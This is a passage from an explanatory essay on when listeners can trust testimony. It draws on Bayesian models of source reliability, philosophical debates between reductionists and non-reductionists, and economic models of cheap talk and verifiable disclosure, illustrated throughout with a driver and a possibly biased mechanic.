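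Von Sydow and colleagues report earlier work in which simulated agents received ten reports from a source of unknown reliability, over 1,000 runs for each setting. Some agents used Olsson's model to revise their trust, while others kept it fixed at about 0.66. The two groups were about equally accurate, though the agents that revised their trust did slightly worse with highly reliable sources. Neither group coped with sources that usually said false things, even though Olsson's model allows for them. An agent that begins by trusting a consistent liar comes to believe her lies, and then counts each further lie as a sign of her reliability. Agents that applied Bovens and Hartmann's model to one report at a time were almost exactly as accurate as those that used Olsson's.

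Agents that revised their trust did better when they knew how often claims of the relevant kind are true, but they still made large errors. The knowledge probably helped because it gave them something independent to compare the reports with.

In newer simulations, groups of 50 agents also talked to each other. Agents that revised their trust approached the truth faster at first, but agents with fixed trust later overtook them when sources were right 66% of the time. In some runs, the agents that revised their trust split into camps with opposite beliefs, and each camp could take the other's statements as evidence for its own view. The agents had no loyalties or motives, so the split came entirely from judging sources by whether they agreed with the agent's own beliefs.

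### Do people revise trust this way?

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments. In one, 99 people rated how convincing they found claims on six topics, from 0 to 10, and then rated them again after learning who had made them. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the source was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Learning that the source was reliable raised ratings by an average of 1.84 points, and learning that it was unreliable lowered them by 0.72. A repeat with 79 people from a different online pool found a rise of 2.23 and a fall of 1.73.

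The falls fit Olsson's model better, since a report from a source that answers at random should leave belief unchanged. But they don't prove that people believed the opposite of what unreliable sources said. Someone may find a claim less convincing when it comes from a bad source without thinking it less probable. An addict who recommends valium may also seem to have a personal interest in recommending it.

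Another 131 people rated the sources before and after hearing the claims. Trust rose by 0.45 points after an expected claim and fell by 1.12 after an unexpected one. In a repeat with 79 people, trust rose by a similar amount, 0.51, but fell by only 0.20, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

The last experiment, with 416 people, made no mention of reliability. Some participants read that a source had made a plausible or an implausible claim, then rated a second claim by the same source on a different question. They found the second claim 0.64 points more convincing if the first had been plausible. People therefore seem to judge speakers by what they say even when nobody asks them to. The participants had only their prior opinions to suggest that the implausible claims were false, so an honest expert with unwelcome news could lose people's trust in the same way.

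Experiments also show trust recovering when other sources agree. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) reports two, each with 100 people. Participants put the probability of a UK stock market crash within six months at about 30%, then read that an economist was completely certain it would happen. Their belief in a crash rose, but their trust in the economist fell. Trust in the first economist recovered as two more agreed. In the first experiment, the data favoured a fall in trust over no change by a likelihood ratio of about 11,000, and the evidence for the recovery was even stronger. The researchers tested only the direction of the changes predicted by Bovens and Hartmann's model, not their size.

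In the second experiment, some participants then learned that all three economists had attended the same school and held the same theories, but not whether the school was any good. They became less confident in the economists and the crash. Participants who learned that the economists had attended different schools did not, although a direct comparison of the two groups' confidence in the crash was inconclusive.

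Madsen and colleagues told participants that a reliable person has relevant information and is willing to say what they believe. Participants gave a single rating for both, so someone who lowered the economist's rating might have thought him foolish or attention-seeking. The experiments show that people revise their trust, but not whether they can tell dishonesty from error.

### When a message is too surprising

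People may also distrust a message because it is rare, even if it would be good evidence when genuine. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give the example of a text message asking for money. We may worry about a family member who sends one, but we are more likely to suspect a scam if it comes from an acquaintance.

Suppose that a relative sends a message asking for money with probability 0.5 if she needs it and 0.1 if she doesn't, and that the corresponding probabilities for an acquaintance are 0.005 and 0.001. The likelihood ratio is 5 in both cases, so a reader who completely trusted the messages would treat them as equally strong evidence of need. Now suppose that he gives a 1% chance to the sender's being a scammer, who always asks for money. The ratio falls to 4.6 for the relative and 1.4 for the acquaintance. If he thought beforehand that each had a 10%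 chance of needing money, the message lowers the probability that the sender is not a scammer from 99% to 93% for the relative and to 12% for the acquaintance.

In Noor and Yang's theory, a listener weighs the official account of where a message comes from against an alternative of his own. His trust is the probability he gives to the official account. It rises if the message was more probable under that account than under the alternative, and falls if it was less probable. Bovens and Hartmann's model is a special case in which the official account is a perfect source and the alternative is a randomiser. Noor and Yang don't test their mathematical theory, but they cite a 2026 experiment in which 95% of participants behaved as though they were not completely confident in their source of information.

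Under the theory, even rational listeners can show a kind of confirmation bias. If the official source is more accurate than the listener's alternative, a listener who is nearly sure of something will find contrary reports surprising, trust the source less, and discount those reports. Listeners with opposite opinions will therefore discount opposite reports.

A listener who doubts a speaker may suspect that she is mistaken or that she is lying, and the two suspicions affect the weight of her answer differently. For example, a driver asks a mechanic whether his brakes need replacing. He thinks there is a 50% chance that she is honest and careful, in which case she would say "yes" for 90% of worn brakes and 10% of sound ones. If he otherwise suspects that she is guessing at random, a "yes" favours worn brakes by a ratio of 2.3, and a "no" favours sound brakes by the same ratio. If he instead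 suspects that she says "yes" to everyone to get the work, a "yes" favours worn brakes by a ratio of only 1.7, but a "no" favours sound brakes by the full ratio of 9, because a mechanic who was lying to get work would never say "no".

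## Is a listener entitled to assume that a speaker is honest?

A driver who gives a mechanic a 50% chance of being honest and careful needs a basis for that figure. If he starts out neutral about her honesty and thinks that liars state the opposite of what they believe, he learns nothing from her answer. Philosophers disagree about whether he needs evidence of her honesty before he may believe her, or may believe her unless he has evidence that she is dishonest.

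### Evidence first

David Hume thought listeners need evidence. In 1748, he wrote that our confidence in testimony is "derived from no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*). Philosophers call this view *reductionism*, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. We hear what someone says, remember that such statements have usually turned out true, and infer that this one probably is too. The evidence must not itself rest on testimony. Otherwise the driver could trust the mechanic because the mechanic's brother vouches for her, and trust the brother because the mechanic vouches for him.

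The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued that Hume could not meet this condition. To check what Alice says, we often ask Bill, and to check Bill we ask Carly. Coady pointed out that Hume's own examples of checking used evidence from other people. James Van Cleve replies that he has personally confirmed thousands of reports, from the existence of the Grand Canyon to the beer in the fridge. He says the proportion of his checks that confirmed the report is what matters, not the proportion of reports he has checked.

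That would be right if the checked reports were a fair sample. But beer in a fridge is easy to check, and a speaker who expects a check has a reason to be honest. Tomoji Shogenji's defence of reductionism partly avoids this problem. He argues that we rely on testimony whenever we form expectations, so each time events go as expected we get a little more evidence that people tell the truth. Nobody plans these checks, so speakers would find it hard to prepare for them.

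Elizabeth Fricker, a British philosopher, argues that the reliability of testimony varies too much by subject to justify trusting it as a whole. Most people speak truly about the music they like but less reliably about politics. Her "local" version of reductionism requires the driver to have reasons to trust this mechanic on this subject and occasion, and to watch for signs that the mechanic is untrustworthy. Critics object that people are poor at spotting false testimony, so few listeners could meet this standard.

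They also object that we seem justified in believing people we know nothing about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller who has just arrived in a new country asks a stranger for directions, and she tells him his hotel is three blocks down the road. He has no idea whether she is honest, or whether people there usually are. Tim Kenyon replies that the traveller can still draw on the context, reasoning, for example, that she gains nothing by sending him the wrong way and could easily have said she didn't know. This reply is convincing, and the same reasoning explains why the mechanic, who earns money if the driver believes her, deserves less trust than the stranger.

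Young children are a harder case for reductionists. Alvin Plantinga imagines a five-year-old whose father tells him that Australia is a large country occupying a whole continent. The boy has never checked what his father says about geography, yet most people would say that he has learned something. Van Cleve accepts that such beliefs have only a practical justification, and Fricker exempts children who are still developing.

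Jennifer Lackey, an American philosopher, argues that young children are a problem both for the view that a listener needs reasons to trust a speaker and for the view that he doesn't. Nearly everyone agrees that a listener should stop believing a report when there is good enough evidence against it. But a child who is too young to weigh reasons for trusting his father is also too young to weigh reasons against trusting him. Sanford Goldberg answers that parents partly make up for this by shielding the child from bad testimony.

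### A right to believe

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid took the opposite view, that nature disposes people both to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. He argued that if trust came from experience, it would grow as we got older, but it is strongest in childhood, and experience restrains it.

Reid's successors, the *non-reductionists*, hold that a listener may believe a speaker unless he has a *defeater*, which is evidence that she is unreliable or that her statement is false. In the formula for reliability, a non-reductionist lets the driver start with *s*, the chance that the mechanic says what she believes, well above 0.5 without any evidence about her. Reid's observation that children trust people is not enough to justify this, because they are right to do so only if the people around them mostly tell the truth.

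Opponents say that such a right would license gullibility. A reader may have no particular reason to doubt an anonymous blog on an arbitrary website, but believing it for that reason alone seems irresponsible. Lackey describes a case in which you see aliens drop a notebook. It appears to be written in English, and you read in it that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no evidence for or against this, and Lackey thinks you would be wrong to believe it.

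Some non-reductionists disagree, and say that excessive suspicion is also a vice. Christopher Green compares trusting testimony to trusting sight. Suppose you are suddenly transported somewhere unfamiliar and see objects through what looks like a window but could be a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. He argues that if you may trust your eyes without first ruling out the screen, you may trust the notebook too.

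The notebook is a poor test of whether we may presume honesty, because its reader doesn't know whether the marks mean what they would in English, or whether the aliens were writing fiction. The blog is a better test, but most readers know that anyone can publish one and that many bloggers are careless. A non-reductionist can count this knowledge as a defeater.

Green also appeals to the law of fraud. Victims can claim that they justifiably relied on a fraudster's statement even if they had no evidence that the fraudster was honest, but not if they had evidence against the statement. This rule may only reflect a judgment that fraudsters should be liable for the losses their lies cause, not a judgment about what their victims ought to have believed.

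Goldberg and David Henderson argue that non-reductionists can also require listeners to stay alert for signs of dishonesty. Non-reductionists who do so hold a view close to Fricker's, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the remaining dispute may be mostly about labels. In the garage, both sides would tell the driver to take account of the mechanic's commission. They would disagree only if the driver had no evidence either way about the mechanic's honesty, which is rare for an adult.

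### Sharing the burden

Several philosophers have looked for a position between the two. Paul Faulkner summarises his in *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust* (Faulkner, Longworth and colleagues, 2012). He rejects a general right to believe what speakers say, because speakers want to influence people, listeners want to be informed, and nothing guarantees that these interests coincide. A listener therefore needs a specific reason to believe a particular statement. But Faulkner thinks trust can itself be such a reason, when it involves a view of the speaker's attitude towards the listener.

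Guy Longworth asks how trust in a speaker could lead to knowledge, since it looks like a practical reason for accepting her word rather than evidence that it is true. On Faulkner's account, trust only makes it reasonable to accept what she says, and the knowledge comes from her. If she doesn't have that knowledge, the listener's trust cannot make up for it.

Lackey's own hybrid view also sets conditions for both people. The speaker must be reliable, but the listener needs only enough evidence that believing her is not irrational. A traveller can have that much evidence about a stranger, but the reader of the aliens' notebook cannot have it about the notebook's author.

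If justification depends on a speaker's actual reliability, you can be justified in believing one stranger and not another even though nothing you know distinguishes them. For example, Rebecca tells you that traffic on one motorway is bad, and Umar tells you that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar is not, but you have no reason to trust one over the other. You would then be justified in believing only Rebecca. This view could still be a correct account of when testimony gives knowledge, but it doesn't help you choose a road, because you can act only on the evidence you have.

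### Could people communicate without general honesty?

Coady and the American philosopher Tyler Burge tried to show that a presumption in favour of testimony does not depend on anyone's track record. Coady imagines that we meet Martians and try to learn their language. We can do so only by matching their sounds to the things around them. If what they said had no regular connection with the facts, we could never work out what it meant. He argues that we must therefore assume testimony is generally reliable in order to understand it at all. According to *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony*, which defends Hume, Coady thought that Hume's demand for individual checking would make communication impossible.

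Peter Graham's counterexample describes people who are honest and understand each other perfectly, but whose perception or memory fails them whenever they think about anything beyond their immediate surroundings. They could share a language and still say mostly false things. We could construct a similar case with lies instead of mistaken beliefs. A community could tell the truth about tables and rain, which is all its children need to learn the words, and lie about whatever their listeners can't see.

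Shogenji turns Coady's argument into support for reductionism. If we can interpret speech only where people mostly tell the truth, then a child who has learned to understand her parents has already collected evidence that they do, so she didn't need a right to trust them in advance.

Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign that a rational being produced it, and that rational beings tend to have true beliefs: "Intelligible affirmation is the face of reason; reason is a guide to truth." He concludes that listeners may accept what they understand unless they have stronger reasons not to.

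The difficulty with assuming honesty is that a rational person may lie when it benefits her. Burge answers that reason has a function of presenting the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests. Someone who lies for personal gain may be acting rationally overall, but she is going against this function. Burge says we can presume that a speaker is fulfilling it if there is no sign of special interests. Graham (2016) reconstructs this answer in detail in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*.

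Graham agrees that we are entitled to accept testimony, but he doubts that this follows from the nature of reason. Something can have a function without fulfilling it reliably. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, and hardly any do. A rabbit's danger detector may give more false alarms than true ones and still keep enough rabbits alive. So even if reason has the function of presenting truth to others, speakers might fulfil it only occasionally. Graham also thinks that reason could have the function of supporting truth without having the function of telling it to others. If he is right, whether people are generally honest depends on facts about human social life, which could differ between a village and a used-car market.

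Burge has since given up part of his theory. *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham, 2018) reports that Burge no longer thinks beliefs based on testimony can be justified independently of experience, but still thinks the reliability of testimony has its basis in reason.

Even if both arguments succeeded, they would establish little about a particular speaker. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 statements a person hears are everyday remarks, 99% of them true, and the other 100 are sales claims, 60% of them true. About 95% of the statements are true, which should be enough to sustain a language, but any given sales claim still has only a 60% chance of being true. On Burge's account, a listener can even be entitled to believe a habitual liar, as long as he has no reason to suspect her. He does nothing wrong in believing her, but his entitlement doesn't make her statement any more likely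 to be true.

### Taking responsibility for a claim

All these positions treat the speaker's honesty as useful because it gives the listener access to what she believes. Richard Moran thinks this leaves out something important. *Getting Told and Being Believed* (Moran, 2005) argues that when a speaker tells someone something, she explicitly assumes responsibility for its truth, and that this is what gives the listener a reason to believe it.

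Philosophers call this the *assurance view*. Its supporters contrast an assurance with ordinary evidence, such as a fingerprint in an ice-cream shop, which is evidence that someone was there whether or not he meant to leave it. An assurance gives us a reason to believe something only because the speaker meant it to. As with a promise, we can hold her to it, ask for her reasons and blame her if she was insincere.

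Moran also doubts that honesty gives very good access to belief. As Putriningrum explains in *The Importance of Sincerity*, Moran points out that people who speak spontaneously and without any wish to mislead can still be confused or deceive themselves about what they think. But the listener does learn which claim the speaker is prepared to stand behind.

Lackey's best-known objection concerns an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you that the ice-cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging testimony. Your friend gave the assurance only to you, but it is hard to see why that would give you a better reason than Evelyn has to believe the shop is open.

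Putriningrum objects that people largely control whether they keep their promises, but a mechanic who says a brake pad is worn cannot make that true by committing to the claim. People also say things before deciding how far they stand behind them, as when a panicking friend shouts that there is a bear. Putriningrum concludes that the speaker's responsibility is better treated as one piece of fallible evidence among others.

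This evidential reply can explain why assurances matter. If a mechanic signs a report saying the brakes are unsafe, she knows that the driver may come back with it if another garage disagrees. That gives her a reason to be honest and to look carefully, so her report is better evidence than a casual remark, both for the driver and for anyone else who reads it. Perhaps only the driver can demand his money back. Moran is right that her telling him creates a special relationship between them, but that relationship seems to affect who may complain more than how likely the brakes are to be unsafe.

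A speaker can also accept responsibility sincerely without having done much to find out the truth. The English philosopher Bernard Williams treated sincerity and accuracy as separate virtues. According to Putriningrum, he held that sincerity begins as a spontaneous inclination to say what one believes, while accuracy is an active effort to weed out false beliefs, including those that come from wishful thinking. Accuracy is therefore one source of competence. A mechanic who glances through the spokes and says exactly what she thinks is sincere but lacks Williams's virtue of accuracy. The driver can find out about her accuracy by asking what she did to check.

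### Is honesty necessary?

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the English philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants from sources of information. An informant tells us something, while a source of information is anything from which we can work something out, such as the rings of a tree. A person can be either. A mechanic who says that it is raining is an informant, but if she walks in with wet hair she is a source of information. Craig argued that people developed the concept of knowledge because they needed to pick out good informants.

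A dishonest speaker can be a source of information. For example, a driver can learn about his brakes by believing the opposite of what a dishonest mechanic says.

Lackey argues that a trusted informant need not believe what she says. In Lackey's example, Stella, a creationist, teaches biology to nine-year-olds. She has read the textbooks and tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she does not believe it. The pupils believe her, and Lackey thinks they now know it, although Stella doesn't.

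Lackey argues against the view that testimony can only transmit knowledge. Its defenders compare testimony with memory, saying that you can't learn from someone's word what she doesn't know herself, just as you can't remember what you never knew. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their two main replies to the case. Robert Audi doubts that the pupils know, because they are taking the word of someone who will deceive them when her job requires it. Harman's argument supports this doubt, since the pupils presumably rely on the false assumption that Stella believes her lesson. The other reply is that the real speaker could be the school board, which knows the lesson and uses Stella to pass it on. Lackey answers that Stella's lessons are reliable and that she acts properly in giving them, so the pupils do nothing wrong in believing her.

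Another of Lackey's examples is a woman who mistakes zebras for elephants and compulsively calls whatever she takes for an elephant a zebra. If these are the only two animals and she makes the same double error with elephants, *s* and *c* are both 0, so the formula for reliability gives an *r* of 1. But her reports are right only because two defects happen to cancel out. If a doctor cured just one of them, everything she said about these animals would be false.

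Stella's lesson is more reliably connected to the facts. Biologists studied fossils, their findings went into the textbook, and the school board requires her to teach them. Similarly, a bank's automated call about suspicious spending can be reliable even though it doesn't express anyone's belief, though philosophers dispute whether such calls count as testimony. In each case, the listener needs the statement to depend on the fact through a link that will still hold the next time he asks.

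A speaker's honest belief usually links what she says to the truth. Other links, such as repeating a textbook, tend to cover fewer questions. If a pupil asks Stella how old a fossil he found on holiday is, the textbook has no answer for her to repeat. She will probably tell him what she believes, and he would be unwise to trust her answer just because her lessons have been right.

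## What can be learned from a speaker who has a reason to mislead?

Stella's job gives her a reason to teach a true lesson that she doesn't believe. A mechanic's job may give her a reason to tell drivers that their brakes need replacing when she believes they are sound. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the mechanic is honest. An honest mechanic says what she believes and is right 90% of the time, while a dishonest one tells every driver to replace the brakes.

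A mechanic has an 80% chance of being honest. If she is honest, she judges brakes correctly 90% of the time and reports what she finds. Otherwise, she always says they are worn. She will therefore say this of 92% of worn brakes (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) and 28% of sound ones (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2), so her report that brakes are worn has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. Her report that they are sound still favours sound brakes by 9 to 1, the same as if she were known to be honest, because only an honest mechanic would make it.

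### Statements against interest

When a mechanic says that a car doesn't need a repair, she makes a statement against interest, because she loses the work. Her "no" therefore carries more weight than her "yes". It also seems to prove that she is honest, and a clever speaker can exploit that impression.

Suppose that dishonest mechanics tell every customer that his wiper blades are fine but his gearbox is failing. A driver who hasn't thought of this trick concludes that his mechanic is honest because she passed up the small job of replacing his blades. He then gives her report that the gearbox is failing a likelihood ratio of 9. If he had allowed for the trick, and had thought the blades equally likely to be good or bad, hearing that they were fine would have lowered his probability that she is honest from 80% to 67%. Her report about the gearbox would then have a likelihood ratio of only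 2.3.

Before giving extra weight to a concession, a listener should compare what the speaker loses by making it with what she could gain from being trusted. He also needs to know her interests. A mechanic who is booked up for a month may want to send drivers away, so a driver should be wary if she says his car doesn't need repairs.

### A model of cheap talk

Many speakers with a reason to mislead want only to push the listener's beliefs a little in one direction. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a speaker can convey through *cheap talk*, statements that the speaker can make freely and the listener cannot check. In *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) sets out a simple version of their model that we can apply to the garage.

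Let θ be how worn the brakes are, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The mechanic sees θ and makes a statement. The driver hears it and chooses *a*, the amount of work to pay for, on the same scale. The driver's loss is (*a* − θ)², so he wants the work to match the wear. The mechanic's loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)², so she wants him to buy slightly more work than the brakes need. Both know the value of *b*, her bias.

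She can't convey the exact wear. If the driver believed her figures, she would add *b* to each. If he then subtracted *b*, she would add 2*b*, and so on without end.

But she may be able to convey something vaguer. Suppose that she says "light wear" when θ is below some cut-off *x*, and "heavy wear" when it is above. The driver's best response is to choose the middle of the range he has heard about, which is *x*/2 for "light" and (1 + *x*)/2 for "heavy". For her to keep to this pattern, she must be indifferent between the two statements when the wear is exactly *x*. Her ideal amount of work is then *x* + *b*, so this must lie halfway between his two choices:

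*x* + *b* = *x*/2 + 1/4, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the driver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. If the wear is 0.29, the mechanic wants him to choose 0.39. This is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "light". If the wear is 0.31, she wants 0.41 and truthfully says "heavy". Economists call this an *equilibrium* because neither can gain by changing their behaviour if the other doesn't change theirs.

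As *b* rises, the cut-off falls, and at 0.25 it reaches zero. She would then never say "light", whatever the wear, so he learns nothing from her statement. With a smaller bias, she can use more categories. A bias of 0.05 allows three, with cut-offs at about 0.13 and 0.47. Each category is 4*b* wider than the one below it, so her statements are vaguest at the end of the scale she wants to push him towards.

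Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium in their model divides the scale into ranges like this. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem.) There is always an equilibrium with a single range, in which the driver ignores whatever the mechanic says, so she has no reason to say anything useful. Wolitzky describes an argument, based on a statement against interest, against expecting this outcome when a better one is possible. A mechanic who has seen perfect brakes wants the driver to choose 0.1, but if he ignores her he will choose 0.5. She would rather admit that there is no wear and have him choose 0. He has reason to believe her, because her bias is toward exaggerating the wear.

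### Why the listener loses without being fooled

The driver is not fooled on average. When he hears "heavy wear", the wear is between 0.3 and 1, with an average of 0.65, so he chooses 0.65. But he cannot tell 0.35 from 0.95. His average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if he had heard nothing and zero if he had known the wear exactly.

He can also be misled in particular cases. If the wear is 0.35, the mechanic says "heavy" and he chooses 0.65, which is 0.30 too high. If she had said "light", he would have been only 0.20 too low. For any wear between 0.3 and 0.4, he would have been better off hearing the other word. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, discuss whether such a speaker deceives the listener. They find it hard to deny that she does if her words are also false, as when she says "completely worn out" for everything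 above the cut-off. She is then lying in almost every case, even though the listener knows what she means.

The mechanic loses too, by an average of the driver's 0.031 plus *b*², or 0.041. If she could commit to reporting the exact wear, her loss would be only 0.01. She can't, because once the driver believed her, she would gain by exaggerating. A reputation for honesty, or a payment that rewards it, can therefore benefit the speaker as well as the listener.

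### Questions on which interests agree

Even a speaker with a very large bias may have no reason to mislead on some questions. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) study salespeople, lobbyists and other experts who always want the listener to go further in one direction. Wolitzky gives a version of their argument in which a seller offers two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which product she sells, so she has no reason to lie about which is better. If each product's value to the buyer, and the value of keeping his money, could be anything from 0 to 1, her advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the buyer.

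A driver can use this by asking, "If I could afford only one of these repairs this year, which should it be?" But Wolitzky points out that the argument is fragile. If the mechanic earns even slightly more on one of the repairs, her answer may depend on that rather than on the car's condition.

Having more than one listener can also make a speaker more honest. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which a speaker who would lie to either of two listeners in private tells the truth when both can hear her. For example, a company might want its investors to think that profits are high and its workers to think that they are low. It could make each claim privately, but a public lie meant for one group would hurt its interests with the other.

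The driver could instead ask two garages and warn both that he will sell the car if they disagree. If each mechanic expects the other to be honest, each does best to be honest too. This fails if they agree beforehand to say "yes", or if they don't believe he would sell.

### Speakers who reveal more than they should

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested the theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer showed a sender one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the sender reported a number to a receiver and was free to lie. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by choosing the true number, and senders earned most when the receiver's choice was above the true number by a fixed bias. Both players knew the bias, and no two students played each other more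 than once.

The table shows correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no connection. (The theoretical figures treat a vague message such as "1 or 3" as a random pick between the two.)

| Sender's bias | Number and message: theory | Number and message: actual | Number and choice: theory | Number and choice: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
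| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

Senders revealed less when their bias was larger, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. But except at the smallest bias, they revealed more than the theory allows. With a bias of 4, the theory predicts that their messages will be worthless and that receivers will choose 5 every time.

Receivers lost money by trusting these messages. With a bias of 4, they averaged 65.8 points, when they could have expected 71.6 by ignoring the messages. The messages contained useful information, but many receivers misinterpreted it. When a sender claimed that the number was 5, the true number averaged 3.25, and in 44% of cases it was 1. A receiver who always chose 3 on hearing "5" would have averaged about 80 points, compared with about 70 for believing the claim.

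Cai and Wang sorted about three quarters of the students into types. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they heard. More calculating senders named the number they wanted the receiver to choose, and more calculating receivers subtracted the bias from whatever they heard. Practice didn't bring the students closer to the theory, at least over 31 rounds. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar behaviour among Taiwanese students, though it was closer to the theory in a simpler game with three numbers.

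People may exaggerate predictably only because these games make them state a number. Minozzi and Woon (2025) tested this in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* with 74 people, mostly students in Pittsburgh. The hidden number ran from −100 to 100, and the sender's bias was 40 or 80, which is 0.2 or 0.4 of the scale. The formula above therefore implies a cut-off of −80 for the smaller bias and no useful communication for the larger.

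Some senders picked a number on a slider, while others could type any message they liked. Minozzi and Woon expected typed messages to bring behaviour closer to the theory, but the messages moved it further away. The correlation between the hidden number and the receiver's choice was 0.64 with typed messages and 0.47 with the slider. Although typed messages left receivers better informed, receivers earned little more because most of the extra earnings went to the senders.

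Senders may reveal so much because they dislike lying, or because they misjudge how receivers will react. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tried to separate these explanations. They put players in teams of two and had teammates exchange advice on how to play, which showed what each expected the other side to do. When senders told the truth about private information, it was in the great majority of cases also their most profitable choice given what they expected. How truthful someone was in a separate task, with no other player to influence, did little to predict how truthful they would be in the game.

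The extra information is not necessarily a sign of good character. Lafky and colleagues also mention an experiment by Matthias Sutter in which many senders told the truth because they expected the receiver to disbelieve it, as Pavel did on the train to Pinsk. A sender who tells the truth for this reason will start lying once she expects people to believe her.

### Claims that can be checked

Everything so far concerns statements that the listener cannot verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with one that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom started in 1981, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. For example, a used-car seller can show or hide an official inspection report but cannot forge it.

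Suppose the report gives the car a mark from 1 to 10, and all marks are equally likely. If buyers assumed that a car without a report was average, they would value it at 5.5. Every seller with a 6 or higher would then show her report. Buyers would realise that the remaining cars had marks from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. Repeating this reasoning leaves only the sellers with a 1, who gain nothing by showing their reports. Buyers should therefore assume that a car without a report has a mark of 1. Sellers disclose nearly all the marks out of self-interest, so buyers don't have to rely on their honesty.

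The argument fails if silence can have an innocent explanation. If half of all sellers never had a report, sellers with marks of 1 to 4 can withhold theirs and pass as sellers who never had one, and a car offered without a report is worth about 4.6 on average. The argument also assumes that buyers ask why they haven't seen a report. Those who don't will overpay for the worst cars.

Frechette (2017) describes a laboratory experiment that compared verifiable and unverifiable messages. Speakers gave more information when their messages were verifiable, and listeners relied on it more. When speakers could commit in advance to a rule for what they would report, verifiable messages became less informative and unverifiable ones more informative. This makes sense, because a seller's silence doesn't reveal a bad mark if she committed to it beforehand, and committing to a rule gives people a reason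 to believe claims they can't check. But verifiable messages carried more information than the theory predicted, and unverifiable ones carried less.

### Selecting true evidence

A speaker who can only show true evidence can still choose which evidence to show. Suppose a car has eight brake pads, and each looks worn with probability 0.5 if the brakes need replacing and 0.1 if they don't. The mechanic shows the driver a genuine photograph of a worn pad. If she chose the pad at random, the photograph favours replacement by a likelihood ratio of 5. If she looked at all eight and photographed the worst, the ratio is only about 1.75, because 57% of cars with sound brakes have at least one pad that looks worn.

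The photograph is genuine, but to judge what it shows about the brakes, the driver needs to know how many pads the mechanic looked at and how she chose this one. Alternatively, he can pick the pad himself. He can also learn from what she doesn't show. If she wants the job, has looked at all eight pads and can't produce a picture of a worn one, the missing picture favours sound brakes by about 110 to 1.

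### What a known lie reveals

Suppose the mechanic says that she took a wheel off to inspect the brakes, and the driver's chalk mark proves that she didn't. On one view, he should treat a known lie as if it had no content. She may have lied to sell him a job, to hide her own laziness or to protect an apprentice, and he can't tell which without knowing more about the garage. On the opposite view, the lie shows what she wants him to believe, which is that somebody has inspected his brakes.

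We can compare these views by assigning probabilities to the motives. Suppose the driver had given a 5% chance to her wanting to sell him a job, 10% to laziness and 1% to a careless apprentice. With any of these motives she would tell this lie 80% of the time, and without one only 1% of the time. After he catches her, the three probabilities rise to about 29%, 59% and 6%. He has learned a lot, since the probability that she has one of these motives has risen from 16% to 94%. But laziness is still exactly twice as probable as salesmanship, because she would be equally likely to tell the lie with either motive.

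To choose between the motives, he needs a lie that one of them explains better, or some knowledge of the garage. If she had invented a measurement showing that the pads were dangerously thin, salesmanship would explain the lie much better than laziness would. The grandmother's false alibi in the English robbery case posed the same difficulty.

A listener can also learn about the subject from a lie, if what the speaker says still varies with the truth. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani in which every statement is false but an alert listener still learns the exact truth. In this model, the speaker suffers a penalty that grows with the size of the lie, perhaps because of guilt.

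If exaggerating adds a loss of *k* times the square of the exaggeration, and the speaker's other losses are the same as the mechanic's, she will overstate everything by *b*/*k*. A listener who knows this can subtract *b*/*k* from what she reports. She won't respond by exaggerating further, as she would with cheap talk, because the added loss from a bigger lie would cancel out the gain. Blume and colleagues call this overstatement "language inflation". It deceives listeners who take the words literally, and it requires a scale with no upper limit. On a scale that stops at 10, sellers of very good cars have no room left to exaggerate, so a buyer who hears "10" can't tell the best car from one that is merely good.

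## Can a questioner make honest answers pay?

Guilt can keep a mechanic's exaggerations predictable. A driver can't control how guilty she feels, but he may be able to choose how he pays her. If he will eventually learn the truth, he can set her pay so that she does best by saying exactly what she believes. If he will never learn it, he can only compare her answer with other people's, so her incentive to be honest depends on how they answer.

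### Answers the questioner can check later

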